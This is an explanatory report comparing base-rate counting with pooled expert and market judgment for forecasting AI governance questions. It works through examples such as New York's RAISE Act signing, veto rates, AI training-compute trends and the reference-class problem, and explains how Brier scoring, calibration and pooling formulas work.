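# Base Rates or Pooled Judgment: Matching Forecasting Methods to AI Governance Questions

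## Two ways to put a probability on a future event

Forecasting in policy work means putting a probability on a future event. The two main methods are to count how often similar events have happened and to combine estimates from several people. AI governance, the work of setting and enforcing rules for those who build and use AI, requires forecasts on questions with hundreds of precedents, such as whether a governor will sign a bill, and on questions with none, such as whether rival governments will jointly halt the training of large AI models.

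One real question at the end of 2025 was whether New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, would become law. The bill set safety rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. Both chambers of the legislature had passed it in June, but by late November Governor Kathy Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it.

One method is to count past outcomes. New York Focus reported in *One hundred and twenty-four laws that almost were* (2024) that Hochul vetoed roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her in her first three full years. At that rate, a bill has about an 86% chance of being signed.

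The other answer comes from asking people who followed the bill. Volunteers post probabilities on Good Judgment Open, and the site combines them. In *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act…* (2025), the combined forecast for yes at one point reached 58.8%, up from about 31% the day before. The jump may have been a reaction to news of the signing. On Manifold, where people bet play money, traders in *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* (2025) put the chance of a signature by December 31 at 49% while the bill awaited the governor's decision.

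Hochul signed on December 19, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The forecast based on the count of vetoes was closer, but one bill is weak evidence, since anyone who says 86% should expect to be wrong about one time in seven. The doubters also had reasons that a count of vetoes leaves out. Technology lobbyists were pressing for changes, and a week before the signing President Trump had issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

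A question is resolved when its outcome is known, so that the forecasts can be scored. Resolving a question can take judgment, because even "become law" can be ambiguous. Hochul often signs a bill only after negotiating amendments to it, and she did so here. The creator of a second betting question, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* (2025), had to decide whether the rewritten act was still the same bill. He gave both texts to two AI models, which agreed that it was, and settled the bets on "Has become law".

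### The basic terms

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In the count above, the reference class was the bills that reached Hochul's desk, and the base rate of survival was 86%.

A different reference class gives a different rate. According to *End of Legislative Session Review 2025*, a report from the New York advocacy group NYPIRG, legislators had introduced 16,765 bills and passed 856 through both houses, or about 5%. That rate is a fair starting point for a newly introduced bill but a bad one for a bill awaiting signature. A forecaster could also go narrower and look only at safety bills for advanced AI that had reached any governor. Before New York's there were two, both in California, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed one and signed the other. The resulting 50% rate is of little use because it rests on only two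 cases. A reference class is outcome-rich when it holds many cases with known results and includes both outcomes, as do the bills that have reached Hochul's desk, some of which were signed and some of which were not.

Some questions concern a quantity instead of a yes or no. Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by continuing its past rate of change. For example, if the computation used to train the largest AI models, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), has quadrupled every year, the forecast is that it will quadruple again next year. The simplest alternative is the no-change forecast, which predicts that the quantity will stay at its latest value. It is a useful minimal benchmark because a method that cannot beat it has added nothing.

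Judgment aggregation means combining several people's probability estimates into one, by a formula, a panel procedure or a market. The simplest formula, though not the best, is the average: estimates of 40%, 60% and 80% become 60%. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that pooling helps because people who work independently make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. In an expert panel, an organizer picks people for their knowledge of the subject and collects their estimates by a fixed procedure, often in private first so that nobody simply echoes the most senior person. A superforecaster is someone picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, regardless of their knowledge of the subject.

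In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event 70% likely expects to gain ten cents by buying. Such purchases push the price up, and observers read the price as a probability. The National Conference of State Legislatures, in *Prediction Markets A New Frontier*, estimates that the two dominant American platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, handled $44 billion in contracts in 2025. Most of Kalshi's volume was sports. A market price differs from a pooled estimate, even when both come from the same people. To compare the two, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had participants state a belief on a 0–100 scale with each trade.

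In this report, "judgment aggregation" means pooling probabilities. In philosophy and economics, the term also refers to a branch of social choice theory, associated with Christian List and Philip Pettit, that studies how a group such as a court can combine its members' yes-or-no votes on connected propositions without contradicting itself.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts expressed in words are hard to score because people interpret the words differently. Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* recounts how Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts in the 1960s to turn phrases from intelligence reports into percentages. "Probable" could mean 30% to one reader and 80% to another. Stating the forecast as a percentage removes this ambiguity.

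The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between a probability and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 86%:

- The event happens: (0.86 − 1)² = 0.02.
- The event does not happen: (0.86 − 0)² = 0.74.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. On the RAISE Act, the count scores 0.02, the Manifold price 0.26, and a 31% forecast 0.48. Some researchers, including Mellers and colleagues, use an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". It runs from 0 to 2, and its scores on yes-or-no questions are exactly double those given here.

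Squaring the error makes reporting what one actually believes the best strategy. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(*q* − 1)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It takes many forecasts to see:

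- A forecaster gives ten bills an 80% chance each, and eight become law: well calibrated.
- A forecaster gives ten bills an 80% chance each, and five become law: overconfident.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. Suppose a governor signs 86 of 100 bills. A forecaster who gives every bill an 86% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.12, but can't tell anyone which bills are less likely to be signed. A second forecaster gives 95% to 80 of the bills, of which 76 are signed, and 50% to the other 20, of which ten are signed. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.088, because the forecasts reflect some knowledge of the individual bills. People hope to gain that knowledge when they go beyond a count.

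### Where the two methods come from

Researchers were comparing the methods long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as type of crime, age and earlier offenses, were favorable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at identifying the men who would succeed on parole but much worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

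Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction collected about 20 comparisons between formulas and professionals, and the formula did at least as well in every one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies of health and human behavior. The formula was clearly more accurate than the professionals in 64 studies, about as accurate in 64, and less accurate in 8. A clear advantage meant a gap roughly as large as 60% correct versus 50%. In most of the studies, the professionals had more information than the formula used.

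This lopsided record bears on AI policy less directly than it might seem to. Researchers made every comparison in areas where they had plenty of cases with recorded outcomes. The losing side was typically a clinician, a counselor or a case conference, and never a pool of hundreds of forecasters whose errors could cancel.

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked why people neglect the record of similar cases even when they have it. They separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what the forecaster knows about the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, the first includes the author, style and plot, and the second includes the usual sales of novels. They thought people rely on the case at hand even when the evidence about it is scanty. Their correction was to pick a reference class, find its average, make an intuitive estimate, judge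 how predictable such outcomes are, and then move the estimate toward the average, further when the outcome is less predictable. They acknowledged that nobody had tested the procedure systematically, and that some problems, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia, are "essentially unique", with little or no record to consult.

The two methods are now called the inside view, which is based on the particular case's plan, obstacles and likely course, and the outside view, which is based on the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view. Their definition included extrapolating current trends, yet many forecasters now call a trend line an "outside view". Ryan Beck, a forecaster at the prediction site Metaculus, rightly objects to this loose usage in *When Should You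 Deviate From the Base Rate?*. A trend in one quantity and a count over many cases can fail in quite different ways, so it is safer to say which one is meant.

The pooling tradition owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His 2005 book drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts had trouble beating even simple statistical models. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues add that the study was never designed to get the best out of people, since it promised them anonymity and had no public winners. In 2011, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began a tournament in which five research programs competed on more than 200 questions about world affairs. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won, and its best pooling methods beat the plain average of a control group by 60%.

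The project moved its most accurate 2% of forecasters into teams of superforecasters, who kept their lead the following year. On forecasts from a question's first week, they averaged 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. Lower scores are better, and these are on a 0-to-2 scale, so they would be half as large on a 0-to-1 scale. The project also gave some randomly chosen forecasters a lesson of about 45 minutes that included looking for reference classes, and the lesson improved their accuracy. So the best-known success of pooled judgment came partly from people who had learned to use base rates.

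### What is at stake for a policy planner

Suppose a New York agency had to decide in December 2025 whether to hire staff for the RAISE Act before knowing if it would be signed. If hiring early costs $1 million and being caught unprepared would cost $2 million, hiring early is worthwhile when the chance of signature is above 50%. The agency would hire early if it relied on the base rate, which was above that threshold, but would wait if it relied on the crowd's forecast of 31%.

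Counting past cases fails when the world has changed. Beck gives the example of American inflation. Early in the pandemic, inflation had topped 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the previous 30. A forecaster could have used those counts to put the chance for a given year somewhere between 0% and 20%. Prices then surged. Beck also stuck too closely to the base rate. AI law has already changed in this way. In 2022, a count of state safety laws for the most advanced AI models would have found none. By July 2026, when Illinois's governor signed one, there were three, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

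Crowds can be wrong too, sometimes even when a relevant base rate is available. In late 2021, traders on the prediction market PredictIt put the chance that President Biden would resign before the end of his term at 22%. The textbook chapter *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) reports one resignation in 58 presidential terms. Biden served his full term. Crowds also overreact to news. Hickman writes that when Myanmar's junta published election rules in early 2023, forecasters on a US government platform raised their probability of an election that year from 35% to 58% in under a month. By December their forecast was near zero.

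Kahneman describes the best-known case in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on decision making. After a year he had everyone privately write down how long a finished draft would take, which is good panel procedure, and the answers all fell between one and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as the others. Kahneman's team took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

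## How to tell whether past cases can supply the forecast

Seymour Fox's recollection of other textbook teams was useful because those teams resembled Kahneman's and he remembered the ones that gave up as well as the ones that finished. Many counts of past cases include cases that are too different or leave out the failures. A forecaster using past cases has to state the outcome, choose a reference class, count the cases, compute a rate or trend, check the result on cases kept out of the calculation, and adjust for the case at hand. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the class and counting its members.

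The routine is still worth learning. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Good Judgment Project's short training lesson improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments. People who build AI forecasters now copy the routine. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs its AI agents to settle on the typical outcome for the reference class before looking at the specifics, so that "a vivid but unrepresentative story" does not dominate the forecast.

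### Stating the outcome

A countable outcome has a date, a source that settles it and a rule for doubtful cases. "Will the governor sign this bill by December 31?" has hundreds of precedents, whereas "Will New York get serious about AI safety?" has no record to consult. The rule for doubtful cases also applies to the precedents, so a forecaster who plans to count the rewritten RAISE Act as signed has to do the same for every earlier bill that Hochul signed after negotiating amendments.

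Some questions have no good record as a whole, but their parts do. About 5.1% of newly introduced New York bills pass both houses, and about 86% of those become law, so a new bill has about a 4.4% chance of becoming law. The second rate has to be measured among bills that have already passed both houses, as it is here. *Classification and Method Selection*, a post by the builder of a forecasting bot, takes the same approach to whether JD Vance will be president on January 20, 2029. It splits the question into five steps, from running for the office to being sworn in, and multiplies illustrative chances between 45% and 99% to get about 27%. Every extra step lowers the product, and small underestimates compound, so a forecaster who estimates each of ten steps slightly too low ends up with a number that is much too low.

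### What a usable class looks like

A class needs enough resolved cases to give a reasonably precise rate. In one count of state AI bills, 144 of 1,208 became law, or 12%. If the cases are independent, a share *p* from *n* cases has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here just under one percentage point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 10% to 14%. Three successes in 12 cases give 25%, with an interval of about 5% to 57%. The simple formula breaks down with so few cases, so the lower limit is instead the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. The New York agency that had to decide whether the chance was above 50% could have acted on the larger count but not on the smaller one, because the smaller count's interval includes 50%.

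Estimating a rate precisely takes many cases because the interval narrows only with the square root of their number. Getting within five points of a rate near 12% takes about 160 cases, and getting within two and a half points takes four times as many. The cases also have to be finished. Many legislatures carry bills over from one year to the next, and a forecaster who counts pending bills as failures gets a rate that is too low. Dropping the pending bills can make the rate too high if bills take longer to fail officially than to pass.

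To supply a forecast, past cases have to include some where the event happened and some where it didn't. No group of rival governments has ever jointly halted the training of large AI models, so the base rate is 0%, a figure that Beck considers rarely sensible. Formulas can turn zero past events into a small probability, but a record with only one outcome can't show which circumstances make the other more likely. Likewise, if a company has published a safety report with each of its last eight models, its record can't show what leads it to skip one.

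For past cases to supply the forecast, the process that produced them should still be running in roughly the same way. Growth in AI chip sales, for example, has slowed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks what goes into AI development, shows the computing power of the chips sold each quarter growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Progress in AI capabilities, by contrast, has sped up. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out. Among models without reasoning, it rose by 6 points a year.

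Forecasters can sometimes see in advance that a trend will break. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for developers' leading language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, developers reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Total training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and this would fall to about 3.6-fold if run length stopped growing and everything else continued. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, so the limit is more a reason to widen the forecast than to lower it by a fixed amount.

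Beck contrasts hair color with missile tests. If 5% of a population has red hair, a random member has a 5% chance of having it. But if North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the last 50 years, the chance of a test next year would not be 5% in the same sense, because officials order tests for political reasons that come and go. Decisions by AI companies are much more like missile tests than like hair color. Beck would still start from the base rate and leave it only if the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. He advises keeping it when in doubt.

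Definitions also have to stay the same over time. If the older entries in a table of training compute cover only a model's initial training run and the newer ones add the reinforcement learning that follows (further training by trial and reward), some of the apparent growth comes from the change in definition. Similarly, if a list of AI bills begins with bills about AI developers and later adds every bill that mentions a chatbot, the passage rate may change even though no legislature has changed its behavior.

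Selecting cases by their outcomes damages a record more. AI incident databases record harms and leave out harmless deployments, such as a chatbot that quotes the right refund policy. They can show how harms divide among types, but not the chance that a particular deployment will cause harm. Similarly, if Kahneman had counted finished textbooks instead of asking Fox, he would have missed the 40% of teams that never finished.

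The wording of a reference class can cause the same problem. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* gives the example of a 2016 article that put Donald Trump's chance of winning the presidency at 3%. Its reference class was candidates who are good with the media but who "could never be president". No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was 0%, which the article raised to 3% because of Trump's strong polling. A class of "AI bills too ambitious to pass" would also build the outcome into its definition.

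Finally, the cases should be independent, or the forecaster should at least know how strongly they are correlated. Legislators borrow AI bills from other states, and a single federal law overriding state AI rules could kill dozens of them at once. If cases come in groups of *m* whose outcomes have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* cases are worth only about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,208 bills are worth about 640 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.8 to 2.5 points. That loss is tolerable for a large class, but for a class of 12 bills, three of them near-copies of one another, correlation could remove most of the evidence.

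### Three models

For a question about one more case of a familiar kind, such as another bill, a suitable forecast is the proportion of past cases that succeeded.

Some events have no list of occasions on which they might have happened. Nobody can count the moments at which a diagnostic system did not fail. Forecasters then count events per unit of time. If *k* events occurred in a period of length *T*, the estimated rate is *λ* = *k*/*T*. The Poisson model assumes that events arrive independently and at a constant rate, and under it the chance of at least one event in a future period *t* is:

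1 − e^(−*λt*)

Suppose a health regulator has recorded 12 serious failures of diagnostic AI in 24 months. The rate is 0.5 a month, and the chance of at least one failure in the next three months is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. Because 12 is a small count, the 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about 0.26 to 0.87 a month, so the chance could be from 54% to 93%. This formula is also inaccurate when events come in bursts, as AI incidents can.

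For a quantity that grows by a roughly constant factor, the standard model is a log-linear trend, a straight line through the logarithms of the past values:

log₁₀ *y* = *a* + *bt*

Here *t* is time in years, *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the slope. The quantity grows by a factor of *g* = 10^*b* each year, so the forecast for *h* years ahead is the current value on the line times *g*^*h*. Epoch AI's slope for the training compute of leading language models is 0.7 a year. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, training compute grows about fivefold a year and doubles every 5.2 months.

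Epoch AI puts a 90% interval of four to six times a year around that figure. It looks like a narrow range, but the error compounds because the forecaster raises the growth factor to a power:

| Years ahead | Growth at 4× a year | Growth at 5× a year | Growth at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 | 216 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 | 7,776 |

After three years, a forecaster who used 4 when the truth was 5 is off by a factor of two.

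The error is milder for a question about when, which is often what a regulator needs to know. For example, a rule might apply to models above a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, 20 times the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Starting from Grok 4, developers would reach the threshold in about 2.2 years if training compute grows fourfold a year, and in about 1.7 years if it grows sixfold. These dates are only six months apart, although the two growth rates give amounts of compute in year three that differ more than threefold.

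*Classification and Method Selection* recommends turning a trend into a probability by simulating many possible paths with the trend and volatility of the past data, then counting the share that cross the threshold by the deadline. It warns that this works poorly when the process might change or the forecast reaches far beyond the data.

Even long trends can break. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) gives the example of single-processor speed, which rose steadily for decades, through several changes of hardware, until engineers ran into limits on energy use and heat around 2004. Muehlhauser takes this as a case where understanding the mechanism worked better than extending the trend, but the experts did a bit less well than that suggests. A researcher who looked into the history for him reported in the comments that industry roadmaps had warned of a possible wall between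 2003 and 2005, but that he had found nobody who predicted it would actually come. The roadmaps of those years still listed future speeds that proved far too high.

### Checking on held-out cases

Almost any model fits the cases it was built from, so a fairer check is to set aside the most recent cases, compute the rate or trend from the older ones, and score its forecasts on the cases set aside. These should be the latest cases rather than a random sample, because the real task is to forecast later cases from earlier ones.

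When the forecast is the same rate for every held-out case, the formula for the expected Brier score gives the actual score if the true probability is replaced with the share of those cases that turned out yes. Suppose 12% of the older bills and 14% of the held-out bills became law. Forecasting 12% for every held-out bill scores 0.121, and forecasting 25%, the rate from the class of only 12 cases, scores 0.132.

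The 12% and 25% forecasts differ in score by only about 0.012, although one is nearly right and the other is almost double the truth. With numbers like these, it takes more than 200 held-out bills to make luck an unlikely explanation for the gap. Someone who tries twenty reference classes and keeps the one with the best score has in effect fitted the model to the held-out cases too, and needs new ones to test it.

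The natural benchmark for a trend forecast is a forecast of no change. In 2023, the computing power of chips sold per quarter grew sixfold, and two more years at that rate would have meant a 36-fold increase. Growth then slowed to 2.5-fold a year, so the increase was about 6.3-fold. Extrapolating from one year of very fast growth was barely better than assuming no change, since the trend forecast was too high by a factor of 5.8 and a no-change forecast would have been too low by a factor of 6.3.

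### Adjusting for the case at hand

Once a class has supplied a starting probability, Bayes' rule shows how far a new piece of evidence should move it. The rule is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the evidence appears when the event is going to happen than when it isn't. A 12% base rate is odds of 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. Evidence that is five times as likely to appear if the bill will become law as if it won't raises the odds to 0.68, which is a probability of 0.68/1.68, or about 41%. Even with this strong evidence, the bill is more likely to fail than pass because so few bills pass.

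The same sum works with whole bills. Suppose half of the bills that become law have a committee chair as sponsor, against a tenth of those that fail, so that the ratio is five. Of the 144 successes, 72 have such a sponsor, and of the 1,064 failures, about 106 do. So 72 of 178 chair-sponsored bills become law, or 40%. (The small difference from 41% comes from rounding the base rate up to 12%.)

Updating on a fact is the same as moving to a narrower reference class, in this case chair-sponsored bills. A forecaster who starts from that class's base rate and also multiplies the odds by five therefore counts the sponsorship twice. Multiplying by a second ratio can cause a similar error when the two facts overlap. If an early committee hearing were also five times as common among successful bills as among failed ones, two separate updates would give 77%. But chairs can schedule hearings on their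 own bills, so a hearing adds much less evidence once the sponsor is known, and 77% would be too high.

When nobody has counted, the ratio is a guess, and guessed ratios can make forecasts worse. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four language models 100 forecasting questions and tried 37 different additions to a plain instruction. Asking for the base rate first improved the average Brier score by 0.011, a gain small enough to be luck. Asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.030, too much for luck to be a plausible explanation, on scores that averaged a little over 0.2. The Bayesian forecasts were also more extreme, averaging about 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain instruction. A likely reason is that the models made up ratios and then trusted them, although the experiment wasn't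 designed to show this. The models were from 2024 and far weaker than today's, but people can also make up ratios and trust them.

Some facts decide the outcome regardless of the base rate. If the legislature has adjourned without voting, the bill has failed, whatever share of earlier bills passed. The forecasting bot in *Classification and Method Selection* looks for this kind of news first.

### The reference-class problem

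The RAISE Act belonged both to the class of bills that had reached Hochul, which gave a base rate of 86%, and to the class of advanced-AI safety bills that had reached any governor, which gave 50%. Beck traces the difficulty of choosing a class at least to 1876, when the English logician John Venn wrote that every thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn thought a narrower class was better because its members are more like the case at hand, but that a class that is too narrow has too few members to count.

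The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class. Many philosophers consider it fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability simply is a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rival views, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, have versions of the same problem. So a forecaster can't avoid it by asking an expert instead of counting past cases, because an expert who answers "30%" has also decided which features of the case matter, only less visibly.

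Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, pin down when the problem bites. If one class lies wholly inside another, a forecaster can follow Venn and use the smaller one for as long as it has enough members. The hard case is two classes that overlap without either containing the other. Their example is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only ten paid:

- Of all the spectators, 99% didn't pay.
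- Of the ten Boy Scouts, one didn't pay, or 10%.
- Of the three Canadians, one didn't pay, or 33%.

Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there, and the chance that he sneaked in could be any of the three. The RAISE Act was in the same position, since it was the only AI safety bill of its kind ever to reach Hochul.

With this much freedom, people can pick the class that suits them, and someone's class will seem right whatever happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called the result "reference class tennis". *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes three ways to classify the arrival of AI that improves itself. A commenter had put it among prophecies of a new world, which supposedly have a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson had put it among the great accelerations of growth, such as farming and industry, and projected an economy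 that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky proposed the origin of life and the start of deliberate design by humans, and concluded from them that expecting things to go on roughly as before would look absurdly conservative.

Yudkowsky accepts some forecasts from past cases. If students plan to finish each essay ten days early but always finish one day early, he would use that record to predict the next essay, because it is like another ball from the same barrel. He requires that the new case differ from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. State bills come close to meeting this condition, but farming, industry and self-improving AI don't.

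Hanson had already answered a stricter version of this in a mailing-list exchange. Yudkowsky had claimed that the cases must be nearly independent and identically distributed, and that there was therefore no such forecast of when AI would arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons don't need so strong a condition, and proposed past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as a comparison class. In the comments on the 2010 post, he added that he had never meant to end the discussion with a single projection, and that the real issue was whose abstractions had proved reliable elsewhere.

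Hanson is right that the condition can be looser than Yudkowsky's 2005 version. Bills are neither independent nor identical, but their passage rate is still informative. As the resemblance between cases gets weaker, though, the forecast depends more on who chose the reference class. Manheim, a superforecaster, makes this point in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020). To judge how long Kim Jong Un will live, one could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or Kim's family, in which his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. The ideal class would be dictators of small nuclear powers who had watched Muammar Qaddafi give up his weapons program and die, but Kim is its only member. Manheim argues that a class always comes from some model of what matters. When he forecast stock prices, he took his probabilities from option prices, and he says he easily beat superforecasters who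 had built models from historical data.

The usual response to the tennis example is to average several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, instead of choosing one. Muehlhauser recommends this, along with saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" as a reminder that there are others. When the sensible classes roughly agree, the choice among them hardly matters. In November 2021, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* estimated the chance that President Biden would complete his term in several ways. The share of all presidential terms that ran their full length gave 84%. Excluding presidents who had left office by the same point in their terms gave 92%, and life tables for a 78-year-old gave 85%.

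Where classes disagree, the weights matter. *Combining forecasts*, a lesson from a university forecasting course, gives each class this weight:

weight = 1/(*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1))

Here *p* is the rate in the class, *N* is its number of cases, and *σ* is the forecaster's estimate of how far the class's true rate might lie from that of the case at hand. A class gets less weight the smaller it is and the less it resembles the case. The lesson uses the formula to forecast whether a book titled *Will* would stay among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction titles for another week. The four classes had between 2 and 15 cases and rates from 20% to 50%. After an upward correction for the broadest class, which included weaker sellers, the weighted average was 34%.

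The RAISE Act is a starker example. Suppose a forecaster sets *σ* at 0.15 for the bills that reached Hochul and at 0.10 for the AI safety bills, which are more alike in content. The first class is so big that its sampling error is negligible, so its weight is about 44. The second has only two cases, so its weight is under 4. The weighted average is 83%, only three points lower than it would be without the two AI bills. The values of *σ* are guesses, but a class of two would have little influence at any reasonable values.

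*Combining forecasts* also describes the limits of averaging. The formula assumes independent classes, but the book's classes overlapped, since every number-one title is also a top-three title. Allowing for the overlap moved the estimate to 36%. Another member of the course staff then noticed that autobiographies tend to stay on the list and that this one was doing especially well, gave a forecast above 50%, and was right. Looking for that kind of information might have been a better use of time than refining the weights. Averaging also doesn't help when every class fails the basic tests, so there's no reason to believe the mean of the estimates from the prophecies, the growth spurts and the origin of life.

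Roth and Tolbert offer a solution for anyone who makes many forecasts of the same kind. Suppose two models of bill passage are equally accurate overall but disagree about 200 bills, with one giving them a 30% chance and the other 10%. Those 200 bills form a reference class. If 24 of them (12%) become law, the 30% forecast was too high, and the model's owner can correct it. By repeating this, forecasters can shrink the disagreement until it covers only a small share of cases. The method needs many cases, so it does not solve the problem for a single individual like Alfred.

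Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and denies that there is a problem. He treats a probability as the output of a prediction method, not a property of the event, so there is no single correct class to find. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and he argues that people should choose one that promises calibration on the set they care about. A state agency that plans around hundreds of bills a year can follow this advice directly by using whichever class has best predicted the number of new laws. Höltgen concedes that someone who faces only a few grave decisions can't assume calibration on so small a set, and that a method's good record on other cases gives only some reason to trust it.

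## How panels and markets turn many opinions into one probability

A planner with no usable class of past cases can still ask people what they think will happen. Even with a good class, someone has to judge how far the current case differs from it. One person's judgment may be poor, so the usual remedy is to ask many people and combine their answers. In 1906, about 800 visitors to a country fair in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox. According to Boston University's *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Prediction Markets*, the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of less than 1%.

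Averaging cancels independent errors but preserves a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of *σ*, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*. The error of the average of *n* forecasts then has a standard deviation of:

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If forecasters are typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, averaging 100 forecasts cuts the typical error to 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average of 100 forecasts is still off by about 10 points, and so is the average of a million. People who forecast AI policy probably read many of the same newsletters, so adding a second hundred of them may improve the average very little.

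### Pooling formulas

Suppose three people forecast whether a state AI bill will become law, and they answer 10%, 20% and 60%. There are several ways to combine them:

- **Mean.** Add the forecasts and divide by three, which gives 30%.
- **Median.** Take the middle forecast, 20%.
- **Geometric mean of odds.** Convert the forecasts to odds (0.111, 0.25 and 1.5), multiply them to get 0.0417, and take the cube root, 0.347. As a probability, that is 0.347/1.347, or about 26%.
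- **Extremizing.** Raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, 0.347 becomes 0.204, or about 17%.

| Method | Pooled forecast | Brier score if the bill fails | Brier score if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Median | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean, extremized | 17% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

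The median would still be 20% if the most optimistic forecaster had said 95%. This limits the effect of ill-founded extreme forecasts, but it also ignores whatever the optimist knew. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to confidence near 0% or 100%. If the most pessimistic forecaster had said 1% instead of 10%, the mean would drop only to 27%, but the geometric mean would drop to 13%. A single forecast of 0% would make it zero regardless of the others, so anyone who uses this formula has to cap extreme forecasts.

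Whatever happens, the Brier score of the mean forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. If the bill fails, the three people score 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.137. The variance is 0.047, so the mean forecast scores 0.09. The mean forecast therefore can't score worse than the forecasters do on average, though it can easily score worse than the best one.

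### When to extremize

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) gives two arguments for adjustments such as moving a forecast from 26% to 17%, even though the result can seem more confident than any forecaster was. First, random errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone who believes 98% can err by twenty points downward but only two upward, so the average drifts toward 50%. The median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does the mean of the log odds, which is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds. Second, each forecaster leaves out what the others know.

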